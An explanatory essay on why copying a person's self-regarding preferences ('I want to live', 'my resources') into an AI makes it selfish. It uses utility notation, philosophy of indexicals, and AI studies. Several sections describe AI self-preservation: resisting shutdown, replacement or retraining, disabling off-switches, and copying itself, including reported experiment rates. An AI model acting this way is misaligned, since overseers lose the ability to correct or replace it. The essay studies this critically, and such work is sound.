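# Self-Regarding Preferences in Human Utility Functions and Why Copying Them Makes an AI Selfish

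## The difference between sharing a person's wants and serving them

A self-regarding preference is a preference about the holder's own condition, such as health, money or rank. Many of people's preferences take this form, and people express them with "I" and "my", as in "I want to live" or "I want to keep my job". Designers who want an AI system to act for someone can try to give it that person's preferences. If they copy these preferences unchanged, "I" and "my" come to refer to the system. The system then looks after itself as the person looked after herself, and may compete with her for the same things. This is a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, but much of the groundwork comes from philosophers and economists who were thinking only about people.

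A robot that watches its principal, the person it acts for, drink coffee every morning can learn that she ranks coffee high among her wants. It should then fetch her a cup. The example comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which warns that "we don't want the robot to want coffee". The paper calls this flaw obvious and easily fixed by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximizing the human's reward. It then turns to a subtler problem, that a person who simply makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher of coffee-making. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) retells the story for lay readers, with a robot that discovers how important coffee is, "not to itself, of course", but to the human.

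The "of course" comes easily because a robot has no use for coffee. But Ann also checks her bank balance, takes her pills and locks the door behind her. These are less comfortable examples, because a robot can hold money and can lock a door against the person coming to switch it off.

"Give the AI our values" can mean two things. The AI can share Ann's wants, so that it wants for itself what she wants for herself, or it can serve them, so that it wants her to have what she wants. Suppose there is one cup left in the pot and Ann says, "I want that cup." A robot that shares her wants would say the same thing and compete with her for it. A robot that serves her wants would say, "I want Ann to have that cup," and pour it for her.

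Some writers on AI don't clearly distinguish sharing a person's wants from serving them. In the forum discussion *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, one commenter hopes that an aligned AI would take on human values as its own, though without necessarily copying how humans behave. That hope is sensible for some values. If Ann wants less cruelty in the world, she loses nothing when the robot wants it too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the 2016 paper, distinguishes serving people (helping them) from sharing their wants (emulating them) in Scientific American, where he writes that some people are evil and "should be neither helped nor emulated". A designer can make mistakes about which wants an AI should serve and which it should share.

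Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, use the term "preference matching" for a common view of alignment with one person. The term can blur the difference between sharing wants and serving them, because it suggests two sets of preferences that look alike. They define it as the view that the AI should act to satisfy the person's preferences as far as possible. They reject this view on other grounds, chiefly that preferences change and depend on context, and would rather hold an AI to the standards of a good assistant. Their objection concerns what it means to serve the person well. It doesn't resolve the problem with "my", since a standard such as "protect my interests" also has to specify whose interests it means.

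### Utility functions and what behaviour can reveal

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Say Ann's function gives coffee 10, tea 6 and no drink 0. She can stay home and have tea for certain, or walk to a café that is open seven days in ten and go without a drink if it is shut. Walking has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is more than 6, so she walks. If the café opened only five days in ten, the expected utility of walking would be 5 and she would stay home. Ann doesn't need to have these numbers in her head. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, mathematicians have proved that any ordering of outcomes that obeys certain axioms of rationality can be represented by a utility function, and economists use the function as a compact description of what she would choose.

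The definition does not specify what the numbers track, so they can rise with Ann's comfort, her daughter's exam results or the number of whales in the sea.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out, from what someone does, the function their behaviour maximizes. People constantly do the same thing. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Russell gives the example of a person at a cash machine. Onlookers see the person as getting money out. Then the person steps back and repeats the process, a camera comes into view, and it turns out that they are acting in a film.

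People are inconsistent, so the usual model makes the probability of a choice *c* proportional to exp(β · E[U(*c*)]), where E[U(*c*)] is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If Ann takes coffee on nine mornings out of ten and tea on the tenth, the odds are 9 to 1, so β times the gap in utility between the drinks must equal the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. Because her choices determine only this product, they don't show whether she is careful with a mild taste for coffee or careless with a strong one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more pessimistic result by Armstrong and Mindermann, that even a bias towards simpler explanations does not rule out the hypothesis that a person is acting to *frustrate* her own preferences.

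Ann behaves the same way whether she wants "coffee for me" or "coffee for Ann", because the person choosing is always Ann. The two descriptions predict different behaviour only when someone else has the function. A robot that copied "coffee for me" would want coffee for itself rather than for Ann. Watching Ann for longer would not settle which description the robot should get, so the designer has to decide.

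### Indexical, agent-relative, self-regarding, other-regarding

Making that decision well takes some vocabulary, and four of the terms are easy to run together.

An indexical is an expression whose reference can shift from context to context. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* entry, John and Mary each say "I am hungry", uttering the same sentence but saying different things. The philosopher David Kaplan called the fixed meaning of such a word its character, and what it contributes on a given occasion its content. The rule for "I" is that it designates whoever utters it (Perry 1997, *Indexicals and Demonstratives*). The speaker's intentions or gestures help to settle the reference of "she" or "that", but make no difference to the reference of "I".

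An indexical term in a utility function is a part that uses "I" or "my", so what it refers to depends on who holds the function. Copying the function word for word to a new holder therefore changes what the term refers to, even if whoever made the copy meant well.

Parfit (1984) introduced the term "agent-relative" for moral theories in *Reasons and Persons*. An agent-neutral theory gives everyone a common aim, for instance that there be less deception. An agent-relative theory gives different people different aims, for instance by telling each person not to deceive anyone *himself*. An agent-relative preference is one whose aim differs from holder to holder. Thomas Nagel's earlier test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* entry sets out, is to write the general rule with a variable *p* for whoever is acting and check where *p* appears. "If an act will make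 someone happy, *p* has reason to promote it" is neutral. "If an act will make *p*'s friend happy, *p* has reason to promote it" is relative, because the description of what *p* has reason to promote itself refers to *p*.

A self-regarding preference concerns how its holder fares, and an other-regarding preference concerns how someone else fares.

"I want to be rich" is indexical, agent-relative and self-regarding, which is probably why people confuse these properties. Ann has other preferences with only some of them.

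| Ann's preference | Contains "I" or "my"? | Does the aim differ between holders? | Whose condition, while Ann holds it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I want to be rich | Yes | Yes | Her own |
| I want my child to do well | Yes | Yes | Someone else's |
| I want to do what I can to end malaria | Yes | No | Mostly other people's |
| The person named Ann should be rich | No | No | Her own |

Love of one's own child is agent-relative but other-regarding. In Parfit's example, a mother called Clare gives her child some benefit when she could have given much greater benefits to a stranger in need. One can criticise Clare, but not for looking after herself, since her child gains. Her preference is agent-relative because another parent with the same preference would favour a different child.

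The "I" in the malaria preference is harmless because everyone who holds the preference wants the same outcome. The pronoun only reflects that people act with the means they have. The encyclopedia entry calls this kind of back-reference trivial and excludes it from the definition of agent-relative reasons, since otherwise every reason for action would count as agent-relative.

Ann's wish that the person named Ann be rich is about herself, but it doesn't contain the word "I", so anyone who adopted it would have exactly the same aim. If the robot adopts it, the wording stays the same but the preference becomes other-regarding, because whether a preference is self-regarding depends on who has it.

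Counting pronouns is thus a poor way to find the preferences that will go wrong. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed a similar test, on which a reason is agent-relative if nobody can state it in full without a word that refers back to the person whose reason it is. The encyclopedia entry objects that, on one respectable view of facts, the fact that a beer would make me happy is the same fact as that it would make MR happy, if those are my initials. Every reason can then be stated in full without a pronoun, so on Pettit's test no reason is agent-relative, not even the egoist's. Nagel's test avoids the objection because it applies to the general rule, in which *p* still appears.

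For Ann herself, the name "Ann" and the pronoun "I" are not interchangeable. If she lost her memory and read in the paper that a person named Ann was about to lose her savings, she might feel sorry for the woman and do nothing about her own account. A robot that is supposed to serve her can use the name instead of the pronoun, as long as the name picks out the right Ann.

### What "selfish" means for a machine

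For a copied utility function, an agent is selfish to the extent that it gives weight to its own condition for its own sake. This is weaker than the everyday sense of "selfish", which is a reproach for too much concern for oneself at other people's expense. Ann is selfish in the weaker sense when she goes to the dentist, which is unobjectionable. A robot that copied her concern for her own upkeep as concern for its own would bear her no malice, but it would have itself to look after. It wouldn't need to be conscious to be selfish in this sense. A term in its utility function that rises with its own battery charge is enough, whether or not it feels anything when the charge runs low.

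An agent is not selfish merely because it maximizes its own utility function. A robot whose function counts only Ann's welfare maximizes its own function and is not selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism discusses the human version of the argument that such an agent is selfish by definition, in which a soldier who sacrifices himself was only doing what he most wanted. If self-interest means satisfying whatever preferences one has, then all intentional action is self-interested, and the claim that people act from self-interest is trivial.

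A robot that serves Ann's wants may still protect itself. Russell (2019) describes self-preservation as a means in his lecture slides, with the line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In the interview, he applies the same thought to the third of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which tells a robot to preserve its own existence. He considers that law unnecessary because a machine that exists to satisfy human preferences already has a reason to stay in working order whenever its survival helps people. If a second robot would bring Ann's coffee just as reliably and with no added drawbacks, the robot that serves her would have no reason left to keep itself running, while a selfish robot would still have one.

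Self-preservation can be dangerous even when it is only a means to another goal. Russell points out in his slides that a robot given an objective has an incentive to disable its own off-switch. He proposes leaving the robot uncertain about what the human wants, so that a human reaching for the switch is evidence that the robot's plan was bad. This reasoning assumes that the robot cares only about the human's payoff. If its utility function also contains a term for its own survival, Ann reaching for the switch is no evidence against that term, and the robot still has a motive to resist.

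### Broad's list of motives

Coffee, money and survival are a haphazard sample of what people want for themselves. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad made a more systematic inventory in *Egoism as a Theory of Human Motives* (1950), an essay on the theory that all human motives are egoistic. Broad wanted to know what the theory could mean, and so began by listing the desires that one might reasonably call egoistic. In paraphrase, they are the desires

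1. to go on living;
2. to have pleasant experiences and avoid unpleasant ones;
3. to be a certain kind of person, with certain abilities and traits;
4. to be able to respect oneself;
5. to own things, or the means of buying them;
6. to have power over other people;
7. to have other people notice, respect, love or fear one.

A castaway with no hope of rescue could still want to live, be comfortable and think well of himself. Power and reputation require other people, and one person's gain in either is often another's loss. A machine could also have some of these desires more easily than others. Survival, property and power have clear counterparts in a computer system that keeps running, controls resources and gets its way. Pleasure and self-respect may have none unless the system has experiences.

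Beyond this list, Broad added that many desires are about other people or things but would be weaker, or would not exist, if those people or things did not stand in some relation to oneself. He called such relations egoistic motive-stimulants and gave ownership, blood relationship, love and friendship, and membership of the same institution as examples. A man wants his own children to be happy far more than he wants the children next door to be happy. He desires the children's good, and the desire is strong because they are his. In the vocabulary above, it is other-regarding and agent-relative. If a designer removed all seven of Broad's egoistic desires from Ann's function, it would still contain the word "my" and give her daughter more weight than the neighbour's daughter.

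## Writing down a person's preferences and choosing what "I" refers to

A designer who deletes Ann's egoistic desires one by one still has to decide what "my" refers to in her preferences about "my daughter". A notation that shows every point at which a preference depends on who holds it would help. An ordinary utility function doesn't show this, because it assigns numbers to outcomes without specifying whose preferences they represent.

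U(*w*, *i*) is the value of world *w* to whoever occupies place *i*. The world is a full account of who has what, as an outsider might record it, and the place is one position in that world, such as Ann's, her daughter's or the robot's. For the preference "I want the last cup", U is 1 if the occupant of *i* has the cup and 0 otherwise. For "The person named Ann should have the last cup", U is 1 if Ann has it and 0 otherwise, whatever *i* is.

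The philosopher David Lewis used a similar device, centered worlds, for beliefs about one's own position. A centered world is a world together with a place in it. *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020), which follows Lewis, borrows the word "boring" from the philosopher Andy Egan. A proposition about centered worlds is boring if, in each world, it holds for all the inhabitants or for none of them. "It is raining in Paris" is boring, but "I am in Paris" is not. By extension, a utility function is boring if U(*w*, *i*) is the same for every *i*, and a designer can copy a boring function to anyone without changing its aim.

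Without *i*, some ordinary wants would be impossible to express. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015), which tries to define mathematically which physical structures have which preferences, includes each structure's position for this reason. Otherwise, identical structures at different times would have identical utility functions, and none could want its own happiness without also having preferences about all the others.

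### One formula, two rankings

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) shows that identical agents can have distinct preferences if the preferences contain a pronoun. For example, two nationalists can both believe in "my country right or wrong" and want different things because they live in different countries. The paper applies this to a thought experiment in which a coin toss decides whether one or two identical copies of a person come into existence. Copies who care only about some cause, such as the number of paperclips in the world, agree on everything, but copies who each want "everything to me!" disagree about which worlds are better because each wants the gain for herself.

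Suppose that Ann's preferences about resources are as follows, with invented numbers:

U(*w*, *i*) = 0.6 ln(own resources) + 0.3 ln(own child's resources) + 0.1 ln(strangers' resources)

"Own" refers to whoever *i* stands for. Strangers are everyone except *i* and *i*'s child, and the formula adds the strangers' resources together. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit worth less than the one before, so going from 10 units to 20 adds as much as going from 20 to 40.

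"Own child" works like the name "ma" in *De Re and De Dicto Knowledge in Egocentric Setting* (2023), a paper on the logic of knowledge. "Ma" refers to the mother of whichever agent uses it, so applying it twice gives that agent's maternal grandmother. The paper also considers a name "se", which refers to whichever agent uses it, as "own" does in Ann's formula.

If the robot is given this formula, the middle term drops out because the robot has no child. In World 1, Ann has 60 units, her daughter 30, the robot 1 and everyone else 9. World 2 is the same except that Ann and the robot have swapped holdings.

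| | World 1: Ann 60, robot 1 | World 2: Ann 1, robot 60 |
|---|---|---|
| U(*w*, Ann) | 3.71 | 1.44 |
| U(*w*, robot) | 0.46 | 2.83 |

Ann prefers World 1 and the robot prefers World 2. They have the same formula and can agree on every fact about both worlds, so Ann couldn't change the robot's preference by giving it better information.

### Literal, redirected and trimmed copies

The designer has three simple options. A literal copy lets "I" refer to whoever holds the preferences, so the AI maximizes U(*w*, AI). A redirected copy makes every "I" refer to the principal, Ann, so the AI maximizes U(*w*, Ann). A trimmed copy leaves out the self-regarding terms, here the one with weight 0.6.

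Suppose the AI has 100 units to divide. Giving one more unit to a party that already has *x* units adds roughly that party's weight divided by *x* to the total. The AI can raise the total by moving units from a party where this figure is lower to one where it is higher, so the best division makes the figures equal. For Ann's weights, this happens at 60, 30 and 10 units, where all three figures are 0.01. Each party receives its weight times 100. If a term drops out, the AI divides the 100 units in proportion to the remaining weights.

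| Copy | What the AI maximizes | Division of the 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Redirected | 0.6 ln(Ann's) + 0.3 ln(her child's) + 0.1 ln(strangers') | Ann 60, her child 30, strangers 10 |
| Literal, no child | 0.6 ln(the AI's) + 0.1 ln(strangers') | The AI 85.7, strangers 14.3 |
| Trimmed | 0.3 ln(Ann's child's) + 0.1 ln(strangers') | Ann 0, her child 75, strangers 25 |

The literal copy treats Ann as a stranger, so it gives her the same weight that she gave strangers. If it spreads the 14.3 units evenly over a hundred people, Ann gets 0.14 instead of 60, and her daughter also gets 0.14. These small shares don't reflect any hostility toward either of them.

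The literal copy keeps more for itself than Ann would because it has no child. Of the 30 units that Ann would have given her daughter, it keeps 25.7 and gives 4.3 to strangers. An AI that counted its successor systems as its children would keep 60 units, give them 30, and leave 10 for strangers, including Ann.

After trimming, the designer still has to decide what "my" refers to. The trimmed copy gives 75 units to Ann's daughter only if the designer has defined "own child" as Ann's daughter and "strangers" as people who are strangers to Ann. If the designer leaves both terms open, all 100 units go to strangers in general, because the AI has no child. If both terms are tied to Ann, she gets nothing. Her own utility function assigns that outcome minus infinity, because ln(*x*) falls without limit as *x* approaches zero. By that measure she would do better with the literal copy, which gives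 her 0.14 units, though a real Ann would presumably have other income.

Something close to a literal copy already exists. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) trained the language model GPT-4o to act as *homo economicus*, the economist's stylised agent who maximizes only his own payoff. They worked out the best moves for such an agent in simple economic games and fine-tuned the model on those moves and the reasoning behind them. The original GPT-4o tended to cooperate too much and ignore incentives, and it consistently favoured others over itself in dilemmas about self-driving cars. The retrained model followed its payoffs more closely and was less willing to buy a car programmed to save the most lives when its family members were at risk.

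GPT-4o has no family, so the words can only have referred to the family in the scenario. In the games, its "own payoff" was the payoff of the role it was playing, and Lu and colleagues made it equally likely to play either role. A utility function that leaves open what "I" refers to can therefore be harmless, or even useful. A shopkeeper's pricing agent that counts the shop's profit as its own works for the shop, but it becomes her competitor if "own" comes to refer to something that the agent can have and she can't.

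### Why watching Ann cannot settle the choice

Ann's behaviour can't reveal whether her utility function contains "I" or "Ann". On the open reading, her function is U(*w*, *i*). On the fixed reading, it is V(*w*, *i*) = U(*w*, Ann) for every *i*. When Ann chooses, *i* is always Ann, so the two functions are equal and give the same probability to everything she does, including her mistakes. If Ann divides 100 units, both readings predict 60, 30 and 10. If the robot divides them, the open reading predicts that it will keep 85.7, while the fixed reading predicts that it will still give Ann 60.

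When several functions fit the same behaviour, an algorithm needs a rule for choosing among them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe earlier algorithms that used a max-margin rule, which favours the function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest gap. This rule can't choose between the two readings here, because the gap is the same on both.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples, and the robot has to learn how much the human prefers one to the other. The human goes first and can make two items. Then the robot acts alone and can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If it has learned weights of 0.8 for paperclips and 0.2 for staples, then 90 paperclips score 72, 50 of each score 50, and 90 staples score 18, so it makes paperclips. A robot that wanted paperclips for itself would have learned the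 same weights from the same demonstration and made the same 90 paperclips, but it would have kept them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rule this out when they set up the game. The reward counts the items that an action produces, and the only stocks in the game belong to the human, so the robot has nowhere to keep any of its own.

Watching more people could make the problem worse. Suppose Ann's neighbour Bob also keeps 60 units for himself, gives 30 to his son and leaves 10 for strangers. The open reading covers both of them with one formula, while the fixed reading needs a new name for each person. A learning system that favours simple explanations would settle on the open reading, which describes people correctly. But putting that formula in a robot would produce the literal copy, with the robot keeping the largest share for itself.

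In unusual cases, even Ann doesn't treat "I" and "Ann" as the same person, as when memory loss leaves her unmoved by news of Ann's savings. This behaviour is evidence that her own wants have the open form, but the designer could still give the robot either version.

Asking which robot Ann would choose settles the matter. She judges the results from her own position, so both readings of her function give the same answer. The redirected copy's division is worth 3.71 to her, while the literal copy's division, which gives her and her daughter 0.14 units each, is worth −1.29, so she would choose the redirected copy. However selfish Ann is, she has no reason to want a robot that is selfish in the same way.

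### Wei Dai's three selfish agents

Copying a selfish agent has different results depending on how its selfishness works. Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011) sets out three ways to build such an agent. Dai wanted to understand human selfishness and thought that building selfish AIs would probably be a bad idea.

An agent can be designed to value only what it perceives through its own inputs. Dai's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns to predict its inputs and acts to get as much reward from them as it can. A commenter finds this a natural account of people, who are "plumbed into" their own nervous systems and feel only their own pleasures and pains. Dai objects that such an agent would not endorse its own design. He uses a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for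 a small payment. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent a large prize, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, it is better to be an agent that pays, but once the coin has landed tails, an agent that counts only the rewards it can still get will refuse.

The discussion under the post includes a simpler case. Someone is about to be copied, and one of the two copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the person has an even chance of ending up as either copy, so the selfish option is worth 0.5 units to them and the generous one is worth 1, and they hope the chooser will be generous. After the copying, the chooser compares 1 unit for itself with none and takes the 1. An egoist of this kind who foresaw the choice would want to become a different kind of agent beforehand.

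In Dai's second design, the utility function concerns the state of the world, never changes, and contains a description of the agent detailed enough to identify it. Such an agent has no wish to rewrite itself. Dai objects that people can't work this way, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain.

In the remaining design, the agent begins by caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation, until it cares only about itself. It too refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, so it would not endorse its own design either. Dai still finds it plausible that people are, or once were, agents whose values narrow in this way or agents that value only their own perceptions. He adds that an AI with narrowing values would best serve its present values by freezing them, so it would turn itself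 into an agent with a stored description. A person might instead regard the narrowing as a mistake and undo it, and someone who undid all of it would no longer be selfish.

One commenter answers the objection about birth by pointing out that an agent doesn't need a description of itself if it can point to itself. The commenter compares this to a file offset, a number that specifies how far into its stored data a computer should look. The number still leads to the right place if someone moves the whole computer to another room, but it leads to different data if someone copies it to a computer with different files. Similarly, Ann's "I" refers to Ann wherever she goes, but it refers to something else once a designer copies it into a robot.

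The three designs behave differently when copied. A robot with a copy of Ann's perception-based utility function seeks good inputs for itself and values Ann only as a source of them. If Ann's selfishness relies on a stored description of her, the description still fits Ann after copying, so the robot serves her without any change to the copied values. If Ann is a narrowing agent and the designer copies her narrowing rule along with her values, the robot will stop caring about her as soon as it observes something she doesn't, even if her values had already narrowed to her before they were copied.

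If a selfish robot froze its utility function by replacing "I" with a description of itself, as in Dai's remark, the function would no longer contain a pronoun to reinterpret. A second robot given a literal copy of that function would then serve the first robot.

### When copying does not make the AI selfish

The argument that copying makes an AI selfish fails if the copy preserves what Ann's "I" refers to instead of the word itself. A designer can do this by writing Ann's name into the function or by making the function refer to whatever Ann prefers. In the discussion of Dai's post, one commenter objects that nobody can put another person's actual utility function into their own, only an estimate of it. The reply is that "You can mix a pointer to it into your own", and that the difference matters when the estimate turns out to be wrong. After learning that Ann had switched from coffee to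 tea, a robot whose function refers to her tastes would bring tea, while one that valued its old estimate of them would still bring coffee.

Some preferences lose part of their meaning when "I" is removed from what is wanted. In the comments on *Foom and Doom 2*, an essay about how advanced AI might behave, one participant argues that an AI that prefers not to commit murder *itself* won't necessarily build that preference into a successor, whereas an AI that wants more human lives will build a successor that wants them too. The other participant suspects that people may quietly convert "I want to be a good friend" into "I want you to continuously thrive", which can be passed on to a successor. The new goal doesn't mention "I", so it is safe to copy, but it leaves out Ann's wish to be the one who helps.

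Even a robot that wants nothing for itself needs some way of thinking about itself. To bring Ann coffee, it has to know which arm is its own and which kitchen it is in. *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* argues that such thoughts differ from others in how they guide action, not in having a special kind of meaning. If so, a designer can remove "I" from the robot's aims without changing what it knows about its own position.

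The argument also fails if "I" can't refer to anything in the AI. If the AI can neither hold resources nor have a child, the first two terms of Ann's formula drop out. The AI then maximizes 0.1 ln(strangers') and gives all 100 units to strangers. It doesn't favor Ann, but it doesn't compete with her either.

Experiments can partly answer whether current language models have anything for "I" to refer to. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put the same text into a conversation as the model's own message, as a user's message and as a system message, which carries standing instructions. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the internal representations distinguished the model's own message from the other two. Seven of these 13 could also identify the message as their own when asked who wrote it. The other 12 models did neither. In six of the seven, Li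 and colleagues then edited the internal representations to mark the model's own message as a user's, and the models almost completely stopped recognising it as their own. In several models, such edits also changed which player the model identified as itself in a guessing game.

This is a minimal kind of self, because the mark follows the role that the conversation assigns, even when the model didn't write the text. A program without the mark isn't necessarily safe, because it can accumulate money in an account registered to it without being able to recognise its own messages.

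Philosophers disagree about where one mind in a language model ends and another begins. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes two more answers. A mind might be the stretch of a single conversation during which one persona is active, so one conversation could contain several minds. Or it might be the machinery in the model that produces a given persona, so the same mind would be present in many conversations. "My resources" would belong to something short-lived on the first view and to something spread across many conversations on the second.

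Training can influence what a model takes "I" to refer to. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open-weight models to identify "I" with one of five things: their weights (the numbers that training produces), the running process, the model family, their goal or their preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues about what it was and when it would cease to exist, from which they had filtered out any statement of a preference or an intention. They then told the model that a maintainer planned to permanently end one of the five things and leave the others unchanged, and asked whether the model approved.

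Every version became more likely to reject the loss of whatever it had learned to call itself. The average increase was 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for the running process, 27 for the family, 8 for the goal and 24 for preferences. Resistance to the other losses fell more often than it rose, so the training did not make the models more defensive in general. The models trained to identify with their weights accepted being shut down and replaced in 74% of answers if an identical system would carry on, but in 18% if the replacement was unrelated.

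The choices were forced and about imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once and didn't copy any person's preferences into the models. But the results bear on what a literal copy of "I want to live" would do. A model that took "I" to be its weights might let someone switch off one machine but object to deleting the last copy of them, while a model that took "I" to be the running process would object to being switched off at all. At least two of the five models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, were also among the seven that recognised their own messages in the experiments by Li and colleagues, so it is unclear whether the same training would work as well on a model that doesn't recognise its own messages.

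## Own survival and bodily needs

Survival comes first on Broad's list of egoistic desires, and it is one of the few that governments quantify. They use the value of a statistical life, which economists calculate from how much people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives the example of a woman who would pay $1,000 to lower her risk of dying in a given year by 1 in 10,000. Dividing $1,000 by 0.0001 gives a value of $10 million. The department's current figure, from its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), is $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. At that rate, Ann would pay $1,420 for the same reduction in risk.

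The department bases its figure on nine studies of how much more employers have to pay people to take riskier jobs. The average was $9.1 million in 2012 dollars, and the department has since adjusted it for inflation and rising incomes.

The figure is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, not the price at which Ann would agree to die. The rate no longer holds once the payment takes up a large part of someone's income. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains it with an example. If 100,000 people each pay $142 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they pay $14.2 million in total and can expect one fewer death among them.

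The figure also doesn't separate people's reasons for wanting to live. Ann could pay the same amount for a safer car whether she wants to go on living for her own sake or because her daughter needs her. A designer who used her spending to set the weight of her survival term might therefore overstate her concern for herself.

If an AI copied Ann's preferences literally and valued money as she does, it would spend $1,420 to lower the chance of its own deletion by 1 in 10,000. Ann's income limits what she can spend on safety, but an AI that managed a company's accounts could spend far more.

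### What "my survival" could refer to

Ann has one body and one life, so she rarely has to ask what counts as her survival. An AI system has several parts that can last for different lengths of time, and "my survival" could mean the survival of any of them.

| "My survival" refers to | The AI could accept | The AI would resist |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Ann switching off one machine while a copy exists elsewhere | Ann retraining it without keeping a backup |
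| The running instance | Ann deleting stored copies that it isn't using | Ann restarting it, even if an identical process takes over |
| The conversation | A move to another machine with the full history | Ann clearing the history |
| The product line | Replacement by the next version | Ann switching to another company's product |

Under the product-line reading, Ann might not notice a problem for years, because the AI would help her install each new version and would obstruct her only when she considered a competitor's product.

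Hao and Ho trained models to identify "I" with different things, and some of their results fit this table. In one scenario, a new deployment had room for only three of the old one's five main features. Models trained to identify with the running process ranked the conversation history and stored memories first 45 percentage points more often than the original models did.

An AI that identifies with its weights can also make itself harder to destroy by copying itself, which Ann can't do. Hao and Ho asked models whether to approve an extra copy that would bring no practical benefit. The original models approved a copy of themselves in 15% of answers. Models trained to identify with their weights, family, goal or preferences did so in 42% to 53%. Part of the increase came from being more willing to approve copies of any system, since approval for copies of unrelated systems also rose, from 0%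 to between 16% and 29%.

### Hunger, pain and sleep

In an AI without a body, "I don't want to be hungry" may refer to nothing, in which case the term drops out of the utility function, as "own child" did. But a designer might define hunger by its function, as a need to maintain one's energy supply. The AI would then want electricity or computing time for itself, which Ann may also want to use.

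*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which energy for computing takes the place of food. Five language models use energy for every token (a word or part of a word) they write, gain energy by answering exam questions correctly, and stop running when they have none left. An answer uses 0.015 × tokens × √size units of energy, with size in billions of parameters. A 10,000-token answer therefore uses 450 units for a model with 9 billion parameters and 300 for one with 4 billion. A correct answer to an easy question adds only 200 units, so a model can run out of energy by writing too many tokens to answer it.

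All the models were told to stay active, but in one condition they were also told to maximize their own energy, and in the other the group's. With the group goal, models donated energy to revive others, sometimes sacrificing their own survival. Needing energy to run didn't by itself make the models selfish, since their behavior depended on whose energy they were told to maximize.

Ann stops wanting food after dinner, but an AI whose substitute for hunger is a logarithmic term for computing time would always want more. If the AI's substitute for pain is a dislike of error reports, it can satisfy that dislike by suppressing the reports. If its substitute for sleep is a wish for idle time, Ann has to wait while it rests.

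### Survival as an end and as a means

Russell's coffee robot protects itself only so that it can fetch the coffee. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had used microeconomics to argue more generally that an efficient system with almost any goal would try to improve itself, protect its goal, acquire resources and avoid shutdown (Chin, 2026, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*). For example, a chess program whose only goal is to win has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off mid-game.

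Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to this argument, saying that survival can help with one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. Predicting what the agent will do would require knowing all its goals and their weights. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats survival as one form of power and defends a version of the argument mathematically. But he proves that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals.

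An AI that values survival as an end and one that values it only as a means can choose differently when they could be replaced. Suppose the AI gives Ann 100 units of service, a replacement would give her 105, and switching costs nothing. Let *s* be the value the AI places on its survival for its own sake, in the same units. Its utility is 100 + *s* if it stays and 105 if it is replaced. For a redirected copy *s* is 0, so it accepts the replacement. A literal copy resists if *s* is more than 5. This assumes that the literal copy cares about serving Ann as much as the redirected copy does. It would normally treat her as a stranger, so a smaller *s* would be enough to make it resist.

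If an AI valued its survival as much as humans value theirs, *s* would be very large. If a unit of service is worth $1,000 and the AI values its own existence at $14.2 million, *s* is 14,200. The AI would resist any replacement that offered Ann less than 14,300 units, 143 times what she gets now. This is only a rough idea of the scale, because the official figure is meant for much smaller risks.

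A redirected copy might even press its own off-button. Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its off-button. If the agent's preferences and planning meet six conditions, it prevents the press when it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and presses the button itself when it prefers what it expects to happen after a press. With 105 units on offer, the redirected copy would press the button, though Ann might prefer an AI that asked her first.

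An AI may resist replacement without valuing its survival for its own sake. If the replacement works only nine times in ten and otherwise provides nothing, its expected service is 94.5 units, and a redirected copy would also want to stay. A more informative test is how much better the replacement has to be before the AI gives way. A redirected copy gives way as soon as the replacement's expected service exceeds its own, while a literal copy holds out until the difference reaches *s*. A benchmark mentioned in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) tests for self-preservation bias by swapping the model's role in decisions about replacing software.

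Hao and Ho's weights-trained models showed that an AI may not regard every replacement as the end of itself. Models trained to identify with their family approved of their replacement in 74% of answers when the substitute was identical and in 28% when it came from another series. Models trained to identify with the running process, which would end either way, approved in 11% and 5% of answers, and the original models in 47% and 58%. Because the substitutes were no better than the models they replaced, even a tiny *s* would cause a refusal, so the results don't show how much service the models would have sacrificed to survive.

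### Do language models already have survival habits?

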